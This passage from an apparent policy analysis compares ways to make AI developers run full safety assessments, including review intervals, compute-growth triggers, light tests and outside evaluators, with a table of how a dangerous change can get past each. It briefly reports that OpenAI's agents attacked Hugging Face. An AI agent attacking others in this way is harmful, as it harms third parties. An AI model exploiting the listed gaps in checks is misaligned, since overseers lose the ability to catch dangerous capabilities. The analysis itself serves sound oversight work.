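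There are also few qualified evaluators, and limited time on site can undermine their work. According to Mother Jones, the three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face initially had two days on site, and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. An evaluator who orders a full assessment would need enough time and staff to check that the company had done it properly.

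### What each remedy misses

The table compares the remedies for a developer with a four-fold trigger. The limits assume that the developer measures growth correctly, and they exclude growth during the assessment.

| Remedy | Limit on change without a full assessment | How a dangerous change can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every six months | 3.9× at 15-fold annual growth; 5.5× at 30-fold | Progress speeds up, or a large release follows just after a review | Deadlines can lead to rushed tests |
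| Comparison with the last fully assessed model | Just under 4× | A thin assessment counts as full | Keeping and retesting old models |
| Fixed reference | Just under 4×, measured from the original | The measure leaves out a dangerous skill | Eventually, a full assessment of nearly every release |
| Running total with no allowance | Just under 4× | Errors build up from one comparison to the next | Needless reviews caused by noise |
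| Light test of every model | None | Every test has the same blind spot | False alarms |
| Outside evaluator who can order a review | Depends on the evaluator | The evaluator has too little access, time or independence | Delays and scarce expert time |

Some of these remedies can be combined without adding many assessments. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a six-month limit and a four-fold trigger measured from the last fully assessed model come due at almost the same time. A developer that followed whichever came first would do about two full assessments a year, barely more than under either rule alone. At 30-fold growth, the four-fold trigger would come first, after about five months. If effective compute stalled while post-training continued to improve, the six-month limit would still require an assessment. Anthropic used this combination from October 2024 to February 2026.

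Light tests of every release would cause some false alarms but could catch a sudden gain in one skill between full assessments. An evaluator with the right to order a review would be most useful when the tests disagreed or the company wanted to count a brief analysis as a full one. Neither addition requires more frequent full assessments by default, so testers would still have time to do them well.
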